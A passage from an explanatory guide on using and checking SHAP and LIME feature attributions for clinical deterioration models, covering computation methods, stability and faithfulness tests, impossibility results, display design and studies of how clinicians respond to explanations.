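The invented patient's table uses the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that marginal and joint-marginal explanations largely agreed. The conditional version differed, spreading credit over more features, and the zero baseline did not match the versions based on real data. In their experiment with analysts, the version shown affected the analysts' confidence but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

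Even this list is incomplete, because the researchers left out versions that need a causal model or a second model to generate realistic patients. A paper that says only that it "used SHAP" therefore doesn't specify which quantity it calculated. Sarpong and Commey make the same point by showing mathematically that, for some pairs of perfectly correlated features, the interventional and conditional values can differ by an arbitrary factor.

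### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Thirty features form about a billion combinations, and the marginal version runs the model once for each combination paired with each reference patient. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are the two usual methods to reduce this computation.

KernelSHAP works with any model. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to predictions for altered records, but it takes the weights from a formula that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

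weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of features that take the patient's values, and C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match both the baseline and the prediction exactly. For the invented patient, the other six rows each get a weight of 1/3. The best fit again gives lactate 17 points, midway between the 12 it adds when it comes first and the 22 it adds when it comes last. Breathing gets 9 and age gets 4. LIME with equal weights on all eight rows gave the same coefficients, but only because the model being explained has no three-way interaction. LIME's constant was 7.5% instead of 10%.

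The two methods differ more as the number of features grows. LIME gives the most weight to records that closely resemble the patient, while KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a record that shares only one feature with the patient and a record that differs on only one. With 30 features, each of these records gets about 40 million times the weight of a record that shares 15, though far more records share 15.

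In practice, KernelSHAP samples the combinations, so its results vary between runs, as LIME's do. Sampling 2,000 combinations with 100 reference patients takes about 200,000 model predictions, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. The fit forces the contributions to add up exactly, even with very few samples, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual contributions have stabilized.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and models built from them, but it does not need to sample feature combinations. It moves down each tree once, tracking the proportion of feature combinations, grouped by size, that would reach each leaf. By additivity, it can then sum the results over the trees. Lundberg and colleagues reduce the running time from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the greatest depth and M the number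 of features. They report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a particular way of filling in absent features. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the 2018 version of TreeSHAP sends the patient down both branches and weights each branch by the number of training patients who took it. This path-dependent version uses the training data in place of a separate reference group. TreeSHAP can also use an interventional approach with a chosen reference group, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes as the version in the 2020 TreeSHAP paper. The two versions give different contributions when features are correlated. KernelSHAP uses the interventional approach by default. To reproduce a chart, an analyst therefore needs the algorithm and its software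 version, the option for absent features, the reference group, the output scale and, for KernelSHAP, the number of samples.

### What a SHAP value does not mean

The 17 points for lactate differ from the amount the predicted risk would fall without lactate. If the analyst replaces only the patient's lactate with values from the reference group, the average prediction drops from 40% to 18%, a fall of 22 points. Training a new model without lactate would give yet another figure, since that model would probably rely more on breathing. The 17 points also don't measure the effect of a one-unit rise in lactate, although Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have read SHAP values this way.

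The intervention in "interventional" SHAP changes only a number in the model's input, so SHAP values should not be read as causal effects in the patient. Lactate, for example, often rises because tissues are short of oxygen. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring the oxygen supply would lower the predicted risk but might not help the patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues add that a feature can have a high SHAP value because it is a proxy for something unmeasured. A large contribution from the number of blood tests ordered, for instance, may reflect how worried the doctors already were.

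SHAP values are also a poor guide to choosing a treatment target, even among features that, unlike age, can be treated. The feature with the largest bar could be the wrong one to change even if the aim were only to lower the model's output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The average prediction stays at zero until every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the final prediction whatever its value. Yet changing one feature by a unit may move the output far more than changing another by a unit. Researchers would need a trial, or an explicit causal model and data that support it, to find out what a treatment would do for the invented patient.

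## Checking an attribution before clinicians see it

LIME and SHAP produce a full set of bars for any model and any patient, even if the model is poor or the computation used too few samples. The chart looks the same either way, so the team responsible for the model has to look for such problems before clinicians see it. Five checks cover most of them:

| Check | What to measure | What failure looks like | What to do next |
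|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the computation | Changes between runs on the same patient and model | Features enter or leave the top of the list, or change sign | Take more samples; show near-ties as ties |
| Retrain on resampled data | Changes between models trained on different random samples of past patients | The models predict equally well but give different lists | Group overlapping features |
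| Compare methods | Agreement between LIME and SHAP, or between versions of SHAP, on one model | Different top features or opposite signs | Find the setting that causes the difference, and choose the method that fits the question |
| Remove top-ranked features | The fall in predicted risk | The fall is no larger than for features picked at random | Don't show the explanation |
| Compare correct and wrong predictions | Attributions where the model does well and where it does badly | The lists look alike | Don't offer the explanation as a way to catch errors |

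The order of the checks matters. For example, a difference between two methods means little if one of them gives different results every time it runs. These checks have no accepted pass mark, so a team should set its own before seeing the results.

### Measuring agreement between two lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies when they would say that two explanations disagree. Most mentioned different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order (18). The researchers turned the answers into six measures, of which three are enough for most checks:

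| Measure | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Number of features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 0 to 1 |
| Sign agreement | Number of features in both top-k lists with the same sign, divided by k | 0 to 1 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features | −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order) |

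None of these checks compares the lengths of bars from different methods. All but one of the interviewees thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. For example, LIME gave the invented patient's lactate 18.7 points and SHAP gave it 17, and both values are correct.

Suppose one explanation ranks lactate, breathing rate and age as the top three features, in that order, and another ranks lactate, oxygen flow and age. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Sign agreement is also 0.67 if lactate and age raise the risk in both explanations, but 0.33 if age raises it in one and lowers it in the other. Rank correlation needs a full ranking. If the model has only these four features, the one missing from each top three ranks fourth. Lactate and age keep their places, while breathing rate and oxygen flow each move by two. The squared rank differences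 therefore sum to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. A patient struggling for air often breathes faster and also receives more oxygen, so both lists may reflect the same breathing problem and lead a doctor to the same examination. If the analyst counts the two features as one item, feature agreement rises to 1. But the features are not always interchangeable. A patient can breathe fast because the blood is too acidic, which often goes with a high lactate, and need no extra oxygen. Clinicians should therefore decide which features belong together before anyone calculates agreement, so that the team can't keep regrouping them until the score looks good.

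The same thing happens with real hospital data. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared global explanations for a model that predicts deterioration on adult wards. The top five features from SHAP and from deep Taylor decomposition, a method for neural networks, had only two in common, but both lists gave breathing a prominent place. SHAP's list included oxygen saturation and minimum oxygen saturation, while the other included oxygen saturation and oxygen flow. The researchers attribute such discrepancies to overlap between features, missing features and errors in the records.

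### Repeating the computation and retraining the model

The first check is for sampling noise, which affects LIME and KernelSHAP but not TreeSHAP. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they settled on 3,000 samples for both methods. On a dataset with seven features, KernelSHAP could use all 128 combinations of features, which eliminated sampling noise. A hospital can increase the number of samples in the same way on a few hundred past patients, then set the number for everyday use.

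The team retrains the model on a new random sample of the past patients and explains the same test patients as before. After about 20 repetitions, it can count how often each feature appears in a patient's top three. Differences don't necessarily mean the explanation method is unreliable, because the retrained models may rely on different features. They still matter, because the hospital will eventually retrain its model, and clinicians may then see different reasons for the same kind of patient.

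*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally good models use the same two features, but one relies more on the first and the other more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it isn't stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is either wrong about one of the models or leaves the order of the two features open, which makes it incomplete.

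Giving up completeness usually does the least harm, because a clinician seldom needs to know which of two overlapping measurements ranked higher. In the earlier example with two lactate columns, a single "lactate" bar would stay at 17 points whichever column the retrained model used. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports grouping. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

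### Comparing methods

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem", in which explanation methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. Of their 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods for neural networks on criminal-justice, credit, news and photographic data. The methods often disagreed, and they tended to disagree more with more features and more complex models. But LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 on photographs, where the features were regions already marked in the dataset.

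In a separate online study, 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another 32% were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

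These data are not clinical and date from 2022. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) applied the same measures to records from two Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a "red flag" alarm within eight hours, and the other whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days. They trained boosted trees and a neural network five times each, then explained individual predictions with SHAP and, for the network, deep Taylor decomposition. They did not test LIME.

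| | Deterioration (adults) | Readmission (children) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature in all explanations | 84% of patients | 55% |
| Same top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| Same top three | under 3% | no figure given |
| Sign agreement between SHAP on the two models: top feature | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sign agreement: top five features | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sign agreement: all features | 0.58 | 0.41 |

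On these figures, a display with one bar would be fairly dependable for deterioration, but a display with three would almost never stay the same when the model and method changed. The test is strict because all the explanations had to match. It also changes the model and the method together, so a team that wants to know whether LIME and SHAP conflict should compare them on the same model.

For deterioration, Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the top feature matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on the boosted trees, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. Much of the gap came from length of stay, which can never match an alarm and was the top feature for 37% of patients with the boosted trees. Without such cases, the match rate was 75–80% for all three.

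This comparison is useful to clinicians, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, a faithful explanation had to rank it first and so fail the test. In the published version of the study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) conclude that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but can help developers find faults in a model.

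Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods during training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting them control how much the methods disagree. Agreement would then result from the training, so it would be a poor reason to believe either explanation.

### What critical-care clinicians make of conflicting explanations

Data scientists seem to care about such conflicts more than clinicians do. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), CSIRO researchers and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from adult, children's and neonatal intensive care across Australia. They asked about the clinicians' experience with decision support, what made them trust it and what explanations added. They then showed them a prototype deterioration alert with two real cases, each explained by two methods, with three factors from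 each method.

In one case, Method 1's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but Method 2 did not include it among its factors. In the other, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct in both cases.

The conflicts did not much trouble the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 described an explanation as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". Three said that different explanations can lead to the same decision, but three also warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them.

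This attitude is sensible if the alert only sends someone to the bedside, but it would be riskier if the explanation determined what they did there. Twelve participants also said they trusted a tool more when it fitted their own thinking, and a neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations this way is much like the data scientists' use of intuition, and it would tend to favour whichever explanation confirmed the clinician's first impression.

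Both alerts in the study were correct, so it can't show how clinicians would handle a conflict when the alert is false. The study also recorded only comments on a prototype from 14 people, recruited through collaborators and referrals, and did not observe their work with patients.

### Removing the top-ranked features

Two explanation methods could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. A removal test checks the explanation against the model. It replaces a feature's value with values from the reference group. If the feature matters to the prediction, the predicted risk should change.

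*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks attributions with two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted risk after removing the features the explanation ranks as relevant, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after removing the features it ranks as irrelevant, and should be small. The paper combines them as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

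The earlier table of eight risks gives all the numbers for the invented patient, whose predicted risk is 40%:

| Feature ranked first | Risk after removing it | Comprehensiveness | Risk after removing the other two | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 18% | 0.22 | 22% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Breathing | 28% | 0.12 | 16% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Age | 34% | 0.06 | 12% | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Picking the top feature at random would score about 0.10 on average. LIME and SHAP both rank lactate first and pass. An explanation that ranked age first would score below chance.

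Fan and colleagues ran this test on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They trained three neural networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. SHAP did better than a random ranking in all nine combinations of model and task, while LIME did worse than random in three. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, did better than LIME in all nine and better than SHAP in seven. LIME may have done badly partly because it had only 200 altered records per patient, compared with 5,000 in the standard software. The results may not apply to boosted trees trained on an ordinary table of features.

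They also advise against LIME and SHAP for such models because both are slow. They estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. That is a serious obstacle for an auditor, but a ward doctor with one alert would wait about two seconds for LIME or eight for SHAP.

Removal tests also have weaknesses. They can create the same impossible patients as LIME, and they favour explanations that fill in absent features the same way the test does. They can also understate the importance of overlapping features. If a model uses both lactate columns, removing one may barely change the prediction, so the analyst should remove the whole group. Krishna and colleagues mention a variant that retrains the model without the top features, but this needs access to the training process, and the new model's behaviour is weak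 evidence about the old one.

### What the impossibility results prove

Even a SHAP explanation that passes these checks can't support every conclusion people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model behaves for inputs close to the patient's, such as whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the lactate were slightly higher.

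The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

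When lactate is a model's only feature, SHAP gives it the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline, which is the model's average prediction over a reference group. Suppose two such models both predict a 40% risk for a patient with a lactate of 4 and both average 10% over the reference group, so lactate gets +30 points in each. In the first model, the predicted risk is still rising at 4, while in the second it peaked at 3.5 and is falling. The averages can still match because the models can also differ at other lactate values. A doctor who took +30 to mean that a slightly lower lactate would lower the predicted risk would be right about the first model and wrong about the second.

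Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, some model has both. A rule that uses only the attribution to choose between "rising" and "falling" therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. In their terms, its sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1. The assumptions are these:

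- The feature takes a continuous range of values, and the reference group includes some outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to take any shape made of straight pieces outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't, and SHAP works well for them.
- The user knows nothing else about the model, and the rule has to work for every model of that type.

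Boosted trees change in steps, so they don't meet the second assumption as written. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for trees in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing, and show that SHAP isn't informative when the model could be any decision tree.

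Because of the third assumption, the theorem describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them patient records. In almost all the tests, SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but it used a narrow neighbourhood and no bins, unlike the software's default settings.

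They advise stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether predicted risk rises with lactate, an analyst can enter a few slightly different lactate values and compare the predictions. They give the example of testing whether a model's output changes by more than 1% when ten features change by up to 5%. With about 20,000 model runs, the test would detect over 90% of sensitive models, with no false alarms. By the same formula, testing one feature would take only five runs. This guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, which boosted trees don't have.

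Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that an attribution method fails when people use it for a question it was not designed to answer. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. SHAP is still a valid way to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. But few ward doctors ask how that difference is divided, so the team should test the answer to the question they do ask.

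### Correct predictions, wrong predictions and familiar lists

The last check uses past patients whose outcomes are known. It compares attributions for groups whose predicted risks were about right with attributions for groups whose predicted risks were clearly too high or too low. Comparing true alarms with false alarms is less useful, because two patients with identical records get identical explanations even if only one of them deteriorates. If lactate dominates the explanations in a group whose predicted risks were too high, and many of those lactate values were estimates for missing tests, the team has found a problem to fix. If the explanations look the same whether or not the predicted risks were accurate, clinicians can't use them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

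The Australian work provides little clinical evidence on this point, because Brankovic and colleagues compared individual explanations only for correct predictions and the interviews used only correct alerts.

Many teams instead ask a clinician whether the explanations make sense. This tests plausibility, which is a poor guide to faithfulness and to accuracy. Suppose a faulty model doubles every risk in the invented patient's table. The baseline becomes 20% and the prediction 80%, and SHAP describes the model faithfully, attributing 34 points to lactate, 18 to breathing and 8 to age. The features, their order and their proportions are unchanged, so a doctor would find the list just as sensible, although the predicted risk is twice what it should be.

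An unfaithful explanation can look as familiar as a faithful one. Developers mostly choose features that clinicians already consider relevant, so almost any three of them make a reasonable list. The attribution for the model that treated asthma as protective looked absurd, but it was correct and exposed a real danger. Teams that discard implausible explanations would miss such warnings.

A clinical review is still worth doing if the team first tests what the reviewers can detect. The team could mix in charts from a deliberately broken model, such as one trained on shuffled outcomes. If the reviewers approve those charts about as often as charts from the real model, their approval is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

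## Choosing what to show clinicians

An explanation that passes these checks is still a list of numbers. The team has to display it so that a doctor can read it between patients, and the choice of display affects how the doctor interprets it. The team could show the invented patient's SHAP values (17 points for lactate, 9 for breathing and 4 for age, on a 10% baseline) in any of the usual formats.

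### The main displays

| Display | What the reader sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | One bar per feature, usually with the longest at the top; bars point one way if they raise the risk and the other way if they lower it | Often omits the baseline and the prediction |
| Waterfall | The same bars placed end to end, leading from the baseline to the prediction | The running totals look like predictions |
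| Force plot | The same bars on a single line, with those that raise the risk pushing against those that lower it | Labels crowd together when there are many features |
| Summary plot | A row of dots for each feature, one dot per patient, coloured by the feature's value | Describes the model over many patients, not the patient in the bed |
| Written text | A sentence or paragraph naming the main features | Can claim more than the values support |
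| What-if statement | The model's prediction after a change in one or more features | Reads like treatment advice |

Waterfall and force plots need contributions that add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, so they suit SHAP but not LIME. LIME's coefficients normally appear in a bar chart.

As a waterfall, the invented patient's explanation goes like this:

- The average predicted risk in the reference group is 10%.
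- High lactate adds 17 points, which brings the total to 27%.
- Fast breathing adds 9 points, which brings it to 36%.
- Age over 75 adds 4 points, which brings it to the patient's predicted risk of 40%.

The model predicts 22% from high lactate alone, as shown in the earlier table, not the 27% in the second step. The running totals depend on how the designer orders the bars, so labeling only the two ends is safer.

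A clinical sentence can carry the same information. Suppose the lactate was 4.1 mmol/L and the patient took 28 breaths a minute:

"The model estimates a 40% risk of deterioration, compared with an average of 10% on this ward. High lactate (4.1 at 14:00, normal below 2) accounts for more than half of the difference. Fast breathing (28 breaths a minute, normal 12 to 20) accounts for most of the rest, and age over 75 for a small part."

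The sentence leaves out the exact points and adds the measurements, a time and the normal ranges. SHAP provides none of these additions, so someone has to program the display to fetch them from the record.

A what-if statement for this patient could read, "With a breathing rate typical of the ward, the model would predict about 28%." That is 12 points below the current prediction, but breathing accounts for only 9 points in the waterfall plot, so a display that shows both should explain why they differ. What-if statements caused two other problems in the cardiovascular study *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Six of the 15 participants at first mistook three alternative scenarios for the same patient's results over time. Others saw the scenarios as a guide to treatment, and one cardiologist warned that a colleague might give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin value.

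### Design choices

Much of the available advice comes from *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 studies of hospital staff's views. Most of its recommendations rest on one to five small studies of what participants said they wanted, so they are better used as starting points for a design than as rules.

**Number of features.** A short list is quicker to read and, as the Australian data on deterioration showed, less likely to change with the model and method. One study in the review recommended leaving out very small contributions, and a participant suggested showing them only when the user clicks. If they are hidden, a waterfall plot needs a bar for "all other features", or its bars won't reach the prediction. That bar shows only the net effect, so it would be zero if five hidden features each added 2 points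 and five others each subtracted 2.

Clinicians in these studies preferred whole-number percentages. One objected that 58.6% suggested a precision for which there might be no evidence. Negative percentages, and percentages that didn't add up to 100, confused people, and SHAP charts often contain both. The invented patient's contributions add up to 30, so a reader who expects a total of 100 might think some are missing. Converting them to shares of that total (57%, 30% and 13%) works for this patient but not when some features lower the risk, because contributions of +40 and −10 would become 133% and −33%. "Points above the ward average" is clumsier but harder to misread. If the model's SHAP values are in log-odds, the team should recalculate them on the probability scale for display.

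A heart failure nurse in the cardiovascular study said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Adding them can make the chart seem to contradict itself, because SHAP compares the patient with the reference group, not with a healthy person. If the average lactate in an intensive care reference group is 4, a patient with a lactate of 3 may get a bar showing that this result lowers the predicted risk, next to a flag marking it as abnormal. Both are correct, but the chart needs a label such as "compared with the average patient in this unit" for the reader to see why.

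**Trends.** Doctors often care more about the direction of a result than its latest value, and a cardiologist in the same study gave a steep rise as an example. If the model uses changes over time, the display can show "lactate rising". If it uses hourly values, a heatmap can have a row for each feature and a column for each hour. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* used heatmaps for vital signs, ventilator settings and sedation, and ordinary summary plots for features that don't change. If the model uses only the latest lactate value, the display should label any trend line as background information. In one study in the review, doctors wrongly assumed that the vital signs and laboratory results on the screen had contributed to a severity score computed from a chest X-ray.

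Because SHAP values add up, a display can group features by organ system and show the total for each group. A participant in a study of children's intensive care liked seeing at once that the neurological group accounted for most of a child's predicted risk of death. Grouping also helps with overlapping features, because it hides the arbitrary division of credit between them. But as with the "all other features" bar, opposing values can cancel out. If fast breathing adds 9 points and a good oxygen saturation takes away 7, the breathing group shows +2 and looks unimportant, so clinicians should be able to open the group and see the individual values.

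Eight of the 15 cardiovascular participants wanted several explanation types together, and one proposed showing SHAP by default with the what-if scenarios a click away. Jung (2026) found that physicians and intensive care nurses need different information, and recommends layered displays that account for the user's role. The top layer should include anything that could change how much a doctor trusts the prediction, such as the baseline, the age of the main results and any value the software filled in, because a doctor who doesn't know that the lactate value is an estimate has no reason to click on it.

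Participants in several of the reviewed studies wanted the display to highlight features they could change, unlike a history of hypertension. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the models and explanations were not designed for this, so the request is risky to grant. A "modifiable" label next to lactate would encourage the doctor to read its 17 points as the benefit of treating it, which SHAP values can't show.

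### The blood-ordering experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether the way advice is presented changes what clinicians do. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each short patient case, they made a decision, received advice from a clinical decision support system and decided again. The advice came in three forms: the result only, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each form had six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the forms between participants.

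The main outcome was weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first judgement and the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a surgeon first plans to order 2 units of blood, the system advises 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. A surgeon who stayed at 2 would score 0, and one who went to 6 would score 1.

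| What clinicians saw | Average weight of advice (approximate) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 60.3 |
| Result with SHAP | 0.61 | 68.5 |
| Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 72.7 |

The usability figures come from the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. The extra material didn't make the system seem more complicated. On a five-point scale, respondents' agreement that it was "unnecessarily complex" stayed just under 2 in all three conditions, while their agreement that they would like to use it frequently rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Trust and satisfaction with the explanation also rose at each step.

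The results varied between groups. Faculty, the most senior clinicians, were the most sceptical at first, and their weight of advice rose from 0.34 when they saw only the result to 0.73 when the display included the clinical interpretation. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance, even though usability and trust clearly increased. The groups were too small to show that surgeons respond differently, but the pattern suggests that clinicians can rate a display much higher without giving its advice much more weight.

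No one saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the design can't show whether the text alone would have worked just as well.

A more serious limit is that neither the abstract nor the supplementary tables state whether any of the advice was wrong. Weight of advice is calculated the same way for good and bad advice. If the surgeon's patient had needed 3 units, moving from 2 to 5 would still score 0.75 but would raise the error from 1 unit to 2. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians accepted the advice more often or more fully when it came with a clinical interpretation, but not that they made better decisions.

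Other experiments have found that explanations have less effect even on acceptance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases each. They saw no extra information, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple display of feature importance. The AI suggestion significantly changed their prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with whether it influenced them, whereas in the blood-ordering experiment trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a tool's output did not significantly change satisfaction, trust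 or understanding.

The tasks and explanations in the blood-ordering and prescribing experiments differed too much to reconcile their results with confidence. One plausible explanation is that a bare list of features adds little for a doctor who already knows which features matter, and that most of the gain comes from telling the doctor what the list means for this patient. This fits the blood-ordering experiment, where the larger gain over showing the result alone came with the clinical interpretation. The prescribing experiment had no equivalent of that interpretation.

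### Which displays clinicians prefer

Four recent studies compared explanation formats. The cardiovascular study showed participants one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and Anchors, a method that gives an if-then rule for the prediction. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used models from the Italian ALFABETO project that predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needs hospital care. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explained predictions of psychosis risk from interview transcripts. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) tested three SHAP displays designed to show changes over time, which explained predictions of whether an intensive care patient would soon need intubation.

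| Study | Participants | Formats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prescribing a dose of transparency* | 15 cardiovascular staff | SHAP chart, counterfactuals, Anchors | SHAP ranked first by 12; mean ranks 1.26, 2.20 and 2.53 |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 clinicians | SHAP, local decision tree, Bayesian network | SHAP preferred overall |
| Fong and colleagues | 28 clinical experts | SHAP by word or by symptom, text summaries, combinations | Chart plus narrative rated highest, 4.32 out of 5; word-level bars lowest, 2.18 |
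| *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* | 206 clinicians, online | Heatmap, force plot, bar chart | Heatmap preferred by about 55%, force plot by 30%, bar chart by 15% |

These results conflict with one another and with the review by Van Dort and colleagues. SHAP did best in the first two studies, but four studies in the review reported that clinicians had trouble understanding SHAP plots or values. Training explains part of the conflict. The cardiovascular staff had a short introduction to each explanation, and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Bergomi and colleagues showed their participants a training video. The kind of plot also matters. A participant in the review who complained of "too many dots" was probably looking at a summary plot, which is a poor choice for a question about one patient.

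The low score for word-level bars in *CHiRPE* is weak evidence against SHAP itself, because a psychiatrist can learn very little from single words out of context. When the researchers averaged the same kind of SHAP values by symptom, such as ideas of guilt, the rating rose from 2.18 to 3.71. This is the best evidence for grouping features in clinical terms, although clinicians had helped design the new formats and participants only gave their opinions in a questionnaire.

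The evidence on whether to use charts or text is mixed. A cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text", and two studies in the review advised against narrative text for critical data. Yet every text format in *CHiRPE* scored above 4, higher than the symptom chart alone. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, which measures how much the prediction changes when one feature is removed (22 points for the invented patient's lactate). Medical students and members of the public said they understood occlusion better and trusted it more. When the researchers accounted for format, occlusion kept its advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people were responding mainly to the text.

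Whether text or a chart works better probably depends largely on the kind of information being explained. Psychiatrists already work with descriptions of what a patient said, while ward doctors compare laboratory results with normal ranges and may have only seconds to do so. Adding a sentence to a chart is also different from replacing the chart with a paragraph. A chart with one sentence is therefore a sensible first design for a deterioration alert, but none of these studies tested it on that task.

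The bar chart that cardiologists liked came last in the intubation study. The cardiologists saw seven results from one moment, while the intubation model used ten features over several hours. The heatmap showed the measurements and their contributions in one view, but participants' answers to factual questions showed that they understood another display better. Preferences also differed by specialty. In the ALFABETO study, infectious disease doctors chose SHAP in 72% of their answers and emergency doctors in only 44%. The emergency doctors chose the decision tree in 36%, and one said it resembled the flowcharts they already have in their heads.

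An explanation format's popularity with clinicians is a weak reason to choose it. The ALFABETO clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had deliberately made half of the predictions wrong.

### Text written by a language model

Writing a clinical sentence by hand for every patient is impractical, so developers increasingly have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, write the text from the SHAP values. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that a waterfall plot is hard to read while putting a patient under anaesthesia, and suggests that such text could make explanations usable without specialist knowledge.

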